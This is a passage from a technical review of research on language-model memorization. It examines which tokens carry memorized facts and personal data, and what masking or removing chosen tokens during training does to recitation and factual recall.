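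Within the recollect class, passages were more likely to be memorized if they contained no rare tokens. This is evidence for the rival view about which texts models recite, and would be expected if a single difficult token can end a recitation. But the models were more likely to recite a suffix when its prefix was surprising, except in the reconstruct class. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that an unusual prefix often has only one continuation in the training data and so identifies it. This explanation also fits Álvarez Lucendo's experiments with distinctive prefixes.

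Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?* (2026), asked whether these classes match anything inside the model. They looked at attention maps, which record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a later one. They trained small image-recognition networks to sort the maps by class, assuming that classes with different mechanisms should produce different-looking maps. They compared 54 ways of dividing the passages and judged each by the lowest F1 score among its classes (F1 combines precision and recall).

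Prashanth and colleagues' scheme scored 64.7%. The networks often confused the recollect class with the others, and Dentan and colleagues suspect that many passages in it have near-copies in the data or follow patterns that the template rule misses. The best scheme scored 89.0% and divides the passages as follows:

- Guess: the model can recite the passage, and the suffix either follows a counting or repeating pattern or overlaps with the prefix by at least half, on one of two standard measures of text overlap.
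- Recall: the model can recite the passage, and neither condition applies.
- Non-memorized: the model can't recite the passage.

Dentan and colleagues report that a significant proportion of recited passages are guesses. The new classification scheme has fewer classes, which makes the task easier, but it still performed much better than the best four-class scheme after an adjustment for chance. The scheme ignores the number of copies. Repetition makes recitation more likely, but there was no evidence in the attention maps that a passage with 1,000 copies is recited by a different mechanism from one with 50.

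The maps for guesses showed activity in the model's early layers, with links from the suffix back to matching places in the prefix. Stoehr and colleagues had earlier found an attention head in an early layer that focuses on rare tokens and seems to help with recitation, but Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in that study's data were computer code. The head may therefore be more important for guesses than for other recited text.

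Recall passages relied more on the last layers and on the few tokens just before each prediction. Dentan and colleagues connect this with a 2024 study by Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts, in which the prefix triggered memory of only a few tokens in the suffix and the model filled in the rest with its general knowledge of language. If recitation usually works this way, it directly supports the storage claim, since most of the recited tokens would need no storage of their own. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody has yet switched off the relevant parts of the model separately for each class. All of the attention maps also come from Pythia models.

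A passage classed as a guess may also require some memory. One such passage is a build file that repeats the same line with a different folder name each time. The model can copy the repeated part from the prefix, but not a new folder name. As with template pages and the form letter, a single label for the whole passage doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of tokens.

### Knowledge that many documents share

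The main objection to counterfactual measures is that they remove one text at a time. Suppose 500 web pages give the boiling point of a chemical. A model trained on 499 of them will reproduce it just as well as a model trained on all 500, so every page has a score near zero. The model must still have stored the number, because English grammar doesn't imply it.

The design of the 400-model experiment makes this effect strong. Each model trained on a random quarter of the documents, so if a text had ten near-duplicates, about 94% of the models that were supposed to lack it had trained on at least one of them. For such a text, the experiment mostly compared models that had all trained on nearly the same text. This was partly deliberate, since Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues wanted their measure to ignore widely shared text.

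Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested the problem directly in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B on short questions and answers. A thousand of the records were unique. Another hundred questions each appeared five times, once with the true answer and four times with a copy of it in which one token had been replaced at random. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the records, and measured how much training on a record lowered the model's loss on it. They also prompted the models with the questions and scored the output against the true answers with BLEU, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

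| Records | Drop in loss from training on the record | Similarity of the model's answer (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The records with near-duplicates scored only about a third as high on the counterfactual measure of memorization, yet the models' answers to them were about five times as close to the original. To find out where the memory came from, Meeus and colleagues calculated how much every record in the data affected every other one. A unique record's own effect was on average nine times that of the next most important record. For a record with near-duplicates, it was only 1.3 times as large, because the model had learned almost the same thing from the other versions.

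This is strong evidence for near-copies, which differed by one token, but weaker evidence for facts that different documents state in different words. In the 400-model experiment, documents that strongly affected predictions for another document nearly always shared long stretches of text with it. The researchers expected larger models to show such effects between documents with the same meaning but different wording, but their models were too small to test that.

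Prior-aware memorization can also miss facts that a model memorized from other passages. For example, one passage that Tiwari and colleagues list with a low ratio ends in the name of Leon Jaworski, a special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal. The low ratio shows only that the model didn't need this passage to learn the name. Their comparison with counterfactual memorization couldn't reveal the problem, because the models trained without a passage still trained on every other passage that contained the same name.

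Which measure to use therefore depends on the purpose. For privacy, removing one text from the training data is close to the right test, since a stranger's phone number may appear in a single document. For copyright, a model's perfect copy of a much-quoted book can matter even if the model didn't need any single copy in the training data to reproduce it. Prashanth and colleagues associate privacy mainly with their recollect class and copyright mainly with their recite class.

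None of these measures supports the intervention form of the claim. Tiwari and colleagues point out that deleting particular documents, or training a finished model to forget them, will mostly fail when the output reflects something common throughout the data. They recommend saving such methods for passages that a model has truly memorized. A developer who wants a model without dangerous knowledge can't follow that advice, because the knowledge they need to remove is shared by many documents. A text that scores near zero when the comparison model lacks only one copy of it could score very high when the comparison model was trained without the whole subject.

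## Sensitive facts that sit in likely continuations

A good deal of sensitive information is easy to guess one token at a time, so protecting only the surprising tokens of a text can leave it unprotected. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, assume instead that sensitive information is hard to guess. They expect highly sensitive information to sit in complex, rare passages, and they doubt that the simple patterns models memorize most easily contain much of it. Their assumption is reasonable for passwords, but not for sensitive information in general.

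### Test results, long names and email signatures

Suppose a clinic's records list an allergy test result for each patient, and 90% of the results are negative. A reference model that has learned this pattern gives "negative" a probability of 0.9, so a negative result has 0.15 bits of surprisal and a positive one has 3.3. A list of 100 results, ten of them positive, has about 47 bits in total. Even a positive result is much less surprising than "lighthouse", which had 13 bits. A rule that selects the most surprising tokens in a record would include the patient's surname but not the test result.

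The leak is only 0.15 bits because a stranger could already have guessed "negative" with 90% confidence, but the number of bits doesn't measure how the answer affects people's decisions. An employer who rejects anyone with a 10% chance of an allergy, and accepts anyone who certainly has none, would accept this person only after learning the result.

A long name can have nearly all its surprisal in the first token. The Welsh village of Llanfairpwllgwyngyll has an even longer official name, and a model given the first few letters can usually supply the rest. If the full name takes 20 tokens, with 15 bits of surprisal at the first and a probability of 0.99 at each of the others, those other 19 tokens have a total surprisal of 0.28 bits. A surprisal rule would flag only the first token. Similarly, the last digit of a book's ISBN is a checksum, so it has no surprisal for a model that can calculate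 it.

A rule can also miss every token in a phone number. If each digit is its own token and all ten digits are equally likely, each has 3.3 bits. A ten-digit number then has 33 bits in total, but a cutoff of 5 bits per token would flag none of it. The number may be even easier to predict in an email signature. Colleagues' numbers often share all but the last two digits, which leaves 6.6 bits, and when the signature appears again further down the thread, the model can copy the number from the earlier message.

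Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, prompted multilingual models with the 100 tokens that came before a phone number in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced about 0.2% of the numbers. In many of these cases, the number was a likely continuation because the prompt already contained most of its digits, for example in a fax number that differed by one or two.

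### Suffixes that are almost right

Exact recitation tests also miss names and numbers that a model has almost learned. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measured how often this happens. They took 1,000 passages from each of seven sources in the Pythia models' training data and used the last ten tokens of each as the suffix. At every position, they gave the model the true preceding tokens and checked whether its top guess was correct. These are the results for Pythia 6.9B, averaged over the sources:

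| Wrong guesses out of ten | Share of passages (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 |
| One | 8.2 |
| Two | 10.6 |
| Three to five | 44.7 |
| Six or more | 26.1 |

Chen and Shokri count every passage outside the first row, 89.5% of the total, as partially memorized. That is far too many, since five correct guesses out of ten may show only knowledge of English. Passages with one or two wrong guesses are better candidates for partial memory, but judging them requires the same counts for unseen text. Code had the highest rate of complete recitation, at over 40%, and it is also easier to predict than most prose.

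Chen and Shokri then tried to correct the wrong guesses by comparing the target with a small reference model from the same family. This recovered fewer than a tenth of the suffixes with one wrong guess and almost none of those with two. It also failed on some suffixes that the target could already reproduce on its own. Even when the target guessed wrong, the correct token was usually among its 20 most likely.

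Ranking candidates by the plain ratio of the two models' probabilities, or equivalently by bits saved, failed completely, probably because the ratio favors words to which the reference model gives almost no probability. A word that rises from 30% to 60% has a ratio of 2, while one that rises from one in ten million to one in a thousand has a ratio of 10,000 and is still very unlikely to be right. Bits saved can help researchers locate memory in a text they already have, but it is a poor way to choose the next word when they are trying to recover a text.

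### Scoring whole spans

Defenders of surprisal can reply that these examples only count against scoring tokens one at a time. The phone number totals 33 bits, which is easy to notice. The village name totals 15 bits, so a rule that flags whole names would protect all 20 tokens. An allergy result is harder to find this way, but if the patient's name is in the same sentence, the name gives the sentence a high total, and flagging the sentence covers both. For signatures, a reference model that has never trained on the company's emails will assign the names and numbers lower probability than one that has.

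Summing surprisal over a span recovers part of what single-token surprisal misses, if someone can say where each span begins and ends. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, define the private information in a text as the summed surprisal of its private tokens only. They fine-tuned models on a dataset whose synthetic personal details were already labeled. They scored each token by its bits saved plus a term for how much the model's other predictions at that position had changed.

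Private tokens scored slightly lower than other tokens on average. In the two highest-scoring sequences, the average scores were 0.45 and 0.44 over all tokens but only 0.24 and 0.18 over private tokens. Two of the ten highest-scoring sequences contained no private tokens. A whole document can therefore score high because of its ordinary text, and in a long document, ordinary text can also hide a strong signal at a few private tokens.

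The same method gave the opposite result on news articles, where tokens in people's names and in the titles of artworks had the highest average scores. So whether a model memorizes surprising personal details best depends on the data. In both experiments, Tao and Shokri also needed something other than surprisal to find the sensitive spans. They used the labels that came with the first dataset, and a program that recognizes names for the news articles.

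Whole-passage scores can also reveal memories that a recitation test misses. Duan and colleagues studied passages that didn't compress well and seemed to occur only once in the training data of Pythia-1B or Amber-7B. They tested each model repeatedly during training by giving it the first 32 tokens of a passage and counting the edits needed to turn its output into the next 64 tokens.

The models never came close to reciting most of the passages. But some passages needed more than 50 edits at one point in training and fewer than ten within the next 10,000 steps, although the model had apparently not trained on them again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. Small random changes to the model's weights could also bring them back. These changes didn't help with passages the model had never memorized or had not yet trained on, so the information must already have been in the weights.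 While the model still couldn't recite the latent memories, its average loss on them was much lower than on other passages, which makes loss over the whole passage a better test than recitation.

It is less clear that one exposure was enough to create these memories, because the filter for repeated text removed only matches of 30 tokens or more. Two of the printed examples are templates: a blog's standard disclaimer and an automated message that directs Spanish speakers to another chat channel. The training data probably contained many shorter fragments of both. If so, these examples are weak evidence about the rare, sensitive passages that Duan and colleagues set out to study.

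Span scores also fail if the sensitive tokens are far from the surprising ones. If the patient's name is at the top of a file and the allergy result is three pages later, no short span contains both. A good reference model may also not exist. For the Pythia models, Tao and Shokri had to use a snapshot of a small Pythia model taken after its first training step. That snapshot assigns low probability to nearly every token, so the comparison largely reflects how confident the target model is.

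### Personal records in the Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues addressed the lack of reference models by training their own. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each standard model has a counterpart trained on the same text plus inserted passages, each appearing 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The standard model is therefore close to an ideal reference for those passages. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset, and the researchers removed web pages that matched them.

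Many of the inserted passages were biographies of invented people, written from a template. Each gave a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a random 32-character identifier. When the prompt included most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset could almost always supply the missing detail after training on 16 copies. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. With the larger dataset, the models needed more copies to reach the same accuracy.

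Whether the models could recall a detail did not depend only on how surprising it was. The identifier holds about 122 random bits, far more than anything else in the biography, yet the models could produce it when given the rest of the biography. When given only the name, they wrote generic statements instead. An occupation holds only a few bits, but a model given the person's name and nationality picked the right occupation from ten options less than half the time, even for biographies with many copies. For the other details, accuracy on this test was nearly perfect when the biography had many copies.

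Email addresses were easy to recover with every kind of prompt. In the example that Wei and colleagues print, the address is the person's first name at a common provider, so a model could partly guess it. But guessing alone can't explain the results, because the larger model trained on the larger dataset chose the correct address from 15 similar ones 86% of the time for biographies with many copies.

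The shared template also makes individual records hard to remove. Wei and colleagues tried three methods of making the finished model forget half of the biographies it had trained on 256 times. All three also damaged its memory of the other half, which it was supposed to keep.

Timing also mattered, since the final model had not retained passages inserted only during the first quarter of training. This result and the latent memories in Pythia can both hold, despite seeming to conflict. Wei and colleagues averaged over all the inserted passages, so a handful of lasting memories would hardly change their result, while Duan and colleagues picked out the few passages that came back.

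### Facts that every reference model has learned

In the Hubble experiments, the standard model could not learn the biographies, however many copies the other model trained on. Outside such experiments, the reference model has usually learned widely repeated facts too, such as that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*. The height of Mount Everest, 8,849 meters, takes about 13 bits if every digit is equally likely, but a capable reference model might give the whole number a probability of 0.95, which leaves 0.07 bits. A surprisal rule would therefore skip the number wherever it appears.

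The same applies to a well-known person's date of birth, or to a private address that many websites have copied. Adding up surprisal over the span doesn't help, because every token in it is likely. Neither does training a reference model without one of the copies, because the model still learns the fact from the others, as with the 500 web pages that give the same boiling point.

A reference model would have to be trained without any version of the fact, including paraphrases, so filtering out exact duplicates would not be enough. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded biographies and found that the models could still supply personal details across different wordings.

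### Details that a model can work out

A model can predict some personal information without having memorized anything about the person. Suppose an employee's email address could follow any of eight common patterns at any of four domains, all equally likely. Anyone who knows the employee's name has a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the address, so the address adds 5 bits of information to the name. If the company uses only one pattern and one domain, the address adds no information.

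*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) tested whether models memorize email addresses and whether they associate each address with its owner. It concluded that models leak memorized addresses, but that the risk to any specific person was low because the models could not reliably connect an address with its owner.

Luo and colleagues examined the link between names and email addresses in 32 languages. Given a person's name, the models produced the correct address in about 0.06% of attempts. Roughly 80% of the successes were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign was usually almost identical to the name. The successes nearly disappeared when the researchers limited the test to addresses that shared little text with the prompt. The models also gave similar probabilities to addresses from the training data and to new ones that overlapped with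 the prompt to the same degree. Eight methods for detecting training data, including one that used a reference model, did little better than chance.

This is good evidence that many apparent leaks are guesses, but the models may still have memorized some of these addresses. A model can memorize an address that is also guessable, and the stricter test leaves those addresses out. The models were also fairly weak by current standards. It makes little difference to an address's owner whether a model remembered the address or worked it out.

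Personal traits can be even harder to trace to particular tokens. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) defines inference as drawing conclusions about a user that their input does not directly state. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models can infer personal attributes from a text in the prompt, and that anonymizing the text offered little protection. *Beyond PII* (2025) points out that deleting a city's name doesn't help much if the writer also mentions one of its landmarks.

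For example, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) used a small sample of a Qwen model's internal state to predict the ages of 300 authors in a synthetic dataset. The predictions were within five years for 47.7% of the authors, compared with 24.0% for always guessing the median age, and the average error was 6.6 years instead of 11.3. Since the authors are synthetic, the result may not carry over exactly to real people, but the predictions did not require the model's training data to contain these authors' ages.

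The Hubble models provide two further examples. Even the standard models, which never trained on the biographies, could sometimes infer a person's nationality from the name, because the two are related in ordinary web text. The researchers also inserted conversations between people playing assigned characters into the training data, but not the descriptions of those characters. For conversations it had trained on 64 times, the best model could pick the username that matched a description from ten options 34% of the time. It did little better than chance when it had to pick the description that matched a username.

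A rule for choosing training tokens can't isolate the description here, whatever reference model it uses, because no token in the conversations states it. Removing a few surprising words would leave most of the clues in place.

### Procedures in ordinary words

Instructions can be useful or dangerous without containing any surprising words. Suppose a bread recipe has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7 under the reference model. Each token then has 0.51 bits of surprisal, and the whole recipe has about 103 bits, more than the 86.6 bits of the lighthouse sentence. The chance that the reference model would write exactly this recipe by luck is about 1 in 10³¹. But a rule with a cutoff of 1 bit would leave the recipe untouched, because every token is below the cutoff.

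Information is spread less evenly in real recipes. If the oven temperature could be any of eight equally likely values, it has 3 bits, and a rule might catch it. But a model that has lost only the temperature can still explain how to mix, knead and prove the dough, and an experienced baker could fill in the rest. Some of the 103 bits also only affect wording, such as whether the recipe says "mix" or "stir". A model can give correct instructions for baking bread without having memorized any particular wording.

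Adding up the surprisal worked for the phone number, but it doesn't work for the recipe. At 3 bits per token, 200 tokens of ordinary prose total 600 bits, which is more than the recipe's total, so the recipe would rank below almost any other passage of the same length. A reference model that had never trained on anything about cooking would assign the recipe a higher surprisal. But to build that model, a developer would first have to separate out the cooking texts, and a developer who can do that could label the cooking passages by subject instead, as Rathi and Radford do with medical text.

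## What happens when chosen tokens are left out of training

Most of the evidence so far comes from models trained on every token of their texts. A more direct test is to keep a model from learning certain tokens and see what it can no longer do. If memorized knowledge is concentrated in those tokens, the model should lose it. Researchers have tried this with random tokens, personal details, names, facts and high-loss tokens, though mostly for practical reasons rather than to find out where knowledge is stored.

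### Loss masking and token removal

Developers can leave a token out of training in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the whole text as usual, but the training code ignores its loss on the chosen tokens. Each token has a weight m, which is 0 if the token is masked and 1 otherwise, and training minimizes

loss = −(m₁ log P₁ + m₂ log P₂ + … + mₙ log Pₙ) ÷ (number of tokens with m = 1)

where Pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. The masked tokens still help the model predict whatever comes after them. In token removal, the developer replaces the chosen tokens with a placeholder before training, so the model never reads them either.

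If a developer masks the loss on "Odalys Brennecke" in the lighthouse sentence, the model doesn't learn to name the keeper, but it can still learn that Odalys Brennecke retired on 14 March 1931. Anyone who types in the name may then get the date. If the developer removes the name instead, the model can learn only that some lighthouse keeper retired on that day. Masking the date has nearly the same effect as removing it, because only a period comes after it.

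### Tokens chosen at random

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, masked the loss on a fixed share of tokens, regardless of what those tokens were, a method they call the goldfish loss. Choosing the tokens at random on each pass would fail, because the model would eventually train on every token of a repeated passage. They therefore computed a number from the 13 tokens before each token and masked that token if the number fell in the lowest quarter of its range. This masks the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If the rule used only seven preceding tokens, it might mask "Power" every time it follows "the Los Angeles Department of Water and", and the model would never learn the name.

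In an extreme test, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained 100 times on 100 Wikipedia articles. It could recite 84 of them after ordinary training, but none when a quarter of the tokens were masked during training.

They also trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that appeared 50 times each, and checked where each attempt to recite a passage first went wrong. When one token in four was masked, 81% of first mistakes were at masked tokens, compared with the 25% expected if mistakes were equally likely at any token. When one in 128 was masked, the figure was 41%, compared with an expected 0.8%. This is good causal evidence that a model memorizes a token mainly by training to predict that token, and that training on its neighbors is usually not enough.

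Less recitation after chosen tokens are left out of training is weak evidence of where facts lie, because slightly lowering the probability of some tokens is enough to stop a recitation. In an example from Hans and colleagues, masking lowers the probability of a third of the tokens in a 256-token passage from 99.9% to 95%, and the chance of a perfect recitation falls from 77% to about 1%. But a token at 95% has only 0.07 bits of surprisal, and all 85 masked tokens have about 6 bits, so a model could retain practically everything in the passage and still almost never recite it.

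*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) later tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that masking only 2% of tokens reduced copying. That is about ten tokens in each 500-token suffix. After 128 exposures to each text, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 (1 means a perfect copy) on most suffixes. The models with masking stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as ordinary models on general benchmarks.

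Models still learn most of the content with this kind of masking. In the test with 100 articles, Hans and colleagues scored how closely the model's output matched the original in meaning. The model trained with masking scored 75%, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model that had not trained on the articles. Adding Wikipedia passages to the training data also improved the smaller models' answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by as much with masking as without it. But the masked models learned more slowly, needing 26.7 billion tokens to match a normal model trained on 20 billion.

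### Personal details and risky text

Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, masked chosen details instead of random tokens. They added an invented email signature, with a postal address, phone number and email address, to 100 company emails and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on them. They gave the model the sign-off and the name and generated 100 continuations. All 100 contained the full signature when nothing was masked in training, and none did when the whole signature was masked. Given an almost empty prompt, the model produced the signature 47% of the time without masking and never with masking.

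A second experiment shows that the model still learns from masked tokens that it reads. Kosireddy and Lucas inserted the phrase "milk represent particular" into 100 emails and ended each with a notice that it had been modified. They wanted the model to produce the notice when given the phrase, but never to reveal the phrase itself. With the phrase masked, the model never wrote it unprompted, and it produced the notice 89% of the time when given the phrase. Without masking, it wrote the phrase in 6% of outputs and produced the notice 75% of the time when given the phrase.

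These results confirm that masking every copy of a passage stops a small model from reciting it. They don't show which tokens of the signature mattered, because the mask covered predictable ones such as "University" along with the phone number. The researchers also counted only exact copies, so their figures would not include partial leaks.

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) taught a model about toxic language by masking toxic tokens, which the model can still read. They called the method SLUNG, for "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate". They trained a nearly finished 1-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion more tokens, 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They used a classifier to score each sentence and masked every token in sentences that were definitely or possibly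 toxic. In another version, they penalized the model for giving a high probability to tokens in the definitely toxic sentences.

Both versions wrote less toxic text than a model trained normally on the same documents. Their internal activity was also more useful for telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Masking did not measurably harm general language ability, with a perplexity of 10.82 on new general text compared with 10.83 after normal training. The penalty slightly raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text, from 17.4 to 17.9.

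A second experiment in SLUNG, on documents about invented entities, is more informative about where facts lie. The models could answer questions about the entities accurately while avoiding their names. A rule based on surprisal would tend to select the names, but most of what a text says about a named thing is in other tokens, and a masked name can still cue that information.

### Facts moved to a database

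In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) excluded the values of facts from the training loss, but not the names. They used a language model to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and stored 54.6 million facts in a database, each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date and August 15, 1769. They then inserted a database lookup into the text just before each stated fact and masked the loss on the value that the lookup returned.

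The date still appears in the sentence after the lookup, and the model does train on it there. But the model can copy the date from the lookup, so the loss on the date is already low, and storing the date in the weights would reduce it only a little.

The table compares the largest of these models, which has 382 million parameters, to an ordinary model of the same size. T-REx measures how well a model completes short factual statements, and FactScore measures the share of facts that are correct in biographies the model writes.

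| Model | T-REx (%) | FactScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0 | 14.0 |
| With masked facts, database on | 58.1 | 31.9 |
| With masked facts, database off | 38.5 | 12.8 |

With the database off, the model scored only about a quarter lower than the ordinary model on T-REx, and the gap on FactScore was even smaller. Some of the remaining score was probably guesswork, since a model that knows a person is French can often guess where they were born. Some may come from facts that the marking missed, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stayed in the weights. The drop is also hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to look facts up may underperform when the database is off. On five tests of general language understanding, the two kinds of model did about equally well.

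Zhao and colleagues also came close to choosing facts by surprisal. They trained an ordinary model and a lookup model for one pass, then ranked the facts by how much higher the ordinary model's loss on the value was than the lookup model's. A large gap usually meant that the fact was obscure, and a small one that it was common or easy to infer. They then moved different shares of the facts to the database, starting with the largest gaps. Perplexity and FactScore kept improving until all the facts were moved, so including the easy ones helped too. But they measured this with the database on, which shows how useful the lookups were, not which facts the model still held in its weights. They also didn't test moving the same number of easy facts first.

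### Names replaced by placeholders

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) used a program to replace names in the training text, including those of people, places, organizations, products and events, with placeholders such as PERSON74. Each name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so the model could follow a story without learning who it was about. The program missed an estimated 10–13% of the names, and the researchers deliberately left dates and numbers in place.

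The researchers trained several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. They fine-tuned each version on the test tasks, then measured its accuracy on factual questions, with and without the relevant text supplied, and on common-sense questions.

| Removed from the training text | Facts from memory (%) | Facts with text supplied (%) | Common sense (%) |
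|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.1 | 43.1 | 55.6 |
| Random tokens, as many as there were names | 28.7 | 44.0 | 56.2 |
| Half of the names found | 20.9 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| Three-quarters of the names found | 9.0 | 47.3 | 58.4 |
| All of the names found | 2.9 | 48.1 | 60.8 |

Removing names lowered the model's factual recall by 31 percentage points, while removing the same number of random tokens lowered it by 5. This is the best controlled evidence that factual recall depends much more on some tokens than on others. The other two scores rose, so the drop in recall wasn't a sign of general damage. Removing half of the names left the model with about 60% of its recall, probably because most well-known names still appeared many times.

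Cohen and colleagues normally replace the names in test questions as well, and no model could say where PERSON74 was born, so the low score may be partly a product of the test. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because a model trained first on ordinary text and then on text without names still scored 28.5%, which would hardly be possible if the questions hid every name. The paper lists a score of 2.9% for the model trained without names on questions with their names intact, but doesn't discuss it. The 28.5% score also shows that removing names later does little to erase what a model has already learned.

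A more basic problem is that a name can be either a question's cue or its answer, and this experiment removed both. If the training text reads "PERSON74 was born on 4 August 1961", the model still trains on every token of the date, which is the surprising part of the sentence. But it can't answer a question about that person's birthday, because nothing connects the date to a name. The collapse in recall therefore doesn't show that the facts were stored at the names. Removing the cues may also explain why recall fell much further than in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which left them in place, although the two experiments used different models and tests.

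The researchers also chose names by type rather than by surprisal, so the program replaced both surprising names, such as an obscure surname, and predictable ones, such as "Presley" after "Elvis".

### Tokens and facts chosen by loss

*Rho-1*, the 2024 study that found tokens whose loss never falls, did choose individual tokens by their loss. Its researchers continued training a model with about 1 billion parameters on math web pages and tracked its loss on separate text. They divided the tokens into four groups:

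| Loss at the start | Loss at the end | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 26 |
| High | High | 11 |
| Low | Low | 51 |
| Low | High | 12 |

About half of the tokens were easy from the start, so there was little left to learn from them. The model learned about seven in ten of the 37% that started with a high loss. The rest of that group stayed surprising, probably because many are impossible to predict.

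The researchers then used a reference model trained on high-quality text to choose which tokens to train on. They computed each token's loss under the model in training minus its loss under the reference, and trained only on the tokens with the largest difference, masking the rest. This is the reverse of bits saved, because it selects tokens that the reference predicts better than the model in training does. The method skips a random access key, which has high surprisal under both models, and also skips tokens that both models predict easily.

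Choosing tokens this way raised accuracy on math tests by up to 30 percentage points. This fits the view that useful learning is concentrated in some tokens, but the useful tokens are those that one model predicts poorly and a better model predicts well. The most surprising tokens overall are often worth skipping. The experiment tested mathematical skill, not recitation or factual recall, so it can't show whether the model memorized the skipped tokens.

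Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, also used loss to choose what to leave out, but they dropped whole facts from the training data rather than individual tokens. They found that when the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, the model learns fewer of them than its capacity allows. The shortfall is worse when some facts appear much more often than others.

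For example, suppose a model has room for 1,000 bits and trains on 200 facts of 10 bits each. If it stores 5 bits of every fact, each correct answer has a probability of 1 in 32, and the model gets about six of the 200 right when it samples its answers. If it trains on only 100 of the facts, it can store all 100 completely.

Ye and colleagues used the training loss to select data with fewer facts and more even fact frequencies. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters memorized 1.3 times as many facts this way as with ordinary training, matching a model about ten times its size trained on all the data. So leaving surprising material out of training can increase how many facts a model knows. Masking surprising tokens to reduce memorization might therefore free up space for the model to memorize other things.

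An appendix to *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* compares high and low loss more directly. The researchers ranked strings from an artificial language by their loss under a reference model. They then trained separate models, each of which kept the lowest-, middle- or highest-loss third of the strings and saw fewer of the others. Two of the researchers' own training schemes led to better predictions on new strings and less contextual memorization than this selection did. Because they selected whole strings, the results can't show which tokens within a string account for the memorization.

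### The missing experiment

These experiments show that masking a passage's tokens can stop a model from reciting it, and that recall of facts about people and places depends heavily on their names. They don't show that memory is concentrated in surprising tokens, because none of these studies masked equal numbers of surprising and predictable tokens and then tested the models on both recitation and facts.

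Such an experiment could start with the design of Wei and colleagues' Hubble models. The researchers would use the standard model as the reference for ranking every token in the invented biographies by surprisal. They would then train four otherwise identical models. One would train on everything. The others would mask the most surprising tenth of the tokens, the least surprising tenth, or a random tenth, with the same tokens masked in every copy of a text.

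If the storage view is right, masking the four blanks in the form letter would leave the model about 40 bits to guess, so it could almost never recite the letter. Masking four of the easy tokens would leave only 0.06 bits, and recitation would hardly change. Four tokens chosen at random would include at least one blank about 29% of the time. For the bread recipe, where every token had the same surprisal, the three kinds of masking should have the same effect.

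Testing recitation alone would not settle the question, as the goldfish results show. The researchers would also need to ask about the facts in new words and in both directions, such as when a person was born and who was born on a given day. If masking the surprising tokens stopped recitation but the model could still answer these questions, that would count against the intervention claim. If it stopped both recitation and correct answers, and masking the predictable tokens stopped neither, the claim would have its first direct support. The biographies would also have to include facts stated in several wordings, because a model could learn a masked detail from another version where it was easier to predict and so was not masked.

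Even though both groups have the same number of tokens, the most surprising tenth supplies much more of the error signal than the least surprising tenth, so masking it might do more damage simply because the model learns less. A fifth model could test this by masking a larger number of moderately surprising tokens with the same total surprisal as the top tenth. If it lost just as many facts, the total number of bits withheld would matter more than how they were concentrated. Repeating each version with the tokens removed from the text would separate the effect of learning to predict a token from the effect of using it as context for predicting others.

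## Choosing tokens to remove a harmful capability

A developer who wants a model without some dangerous skill has to decide which parts of the training text to withhold. Surprisal measures how hard a token is to guess, which has little to do with whether the token would help someone do harm. Its advantage is that any language model can calculate it without labeled examples.

### Surprisal and subject

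Suppose the developer wants to remove medical knowledge, the harmless stand-in that Rathi and Radford chose. Medical text can be surprising or predictable, and so can everything else:

| | Medical | Not medical |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | The dose of an unfamiliar drug | The final score of a football match |
| Predictable | "Wash the wound with clean water" | "Thank you for your time" |

A surprisal rule withholds the top row instead of the left column, which the developer wants to withhold. A dose that could be any of 64 equally likely values has 6 bits of surprisal. A football score also has 6 bits if each team is equally likely to score anything from zero to seven goals, so no surprisal cutoff can separate the two. The rule also misses the instruction about the wound, for the same reason it missed the bread recipe.

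Suppose one token in five is medical, and medical tokens are no more surprising than others. A rule that withholds the most surprising fifth of all tokens would catch only a fifth of the medical ones, and four-fifths of the tokens it withheld would not be medical. In practice, the rule would probably do somewhat better, because medicine has many rare technical terms.

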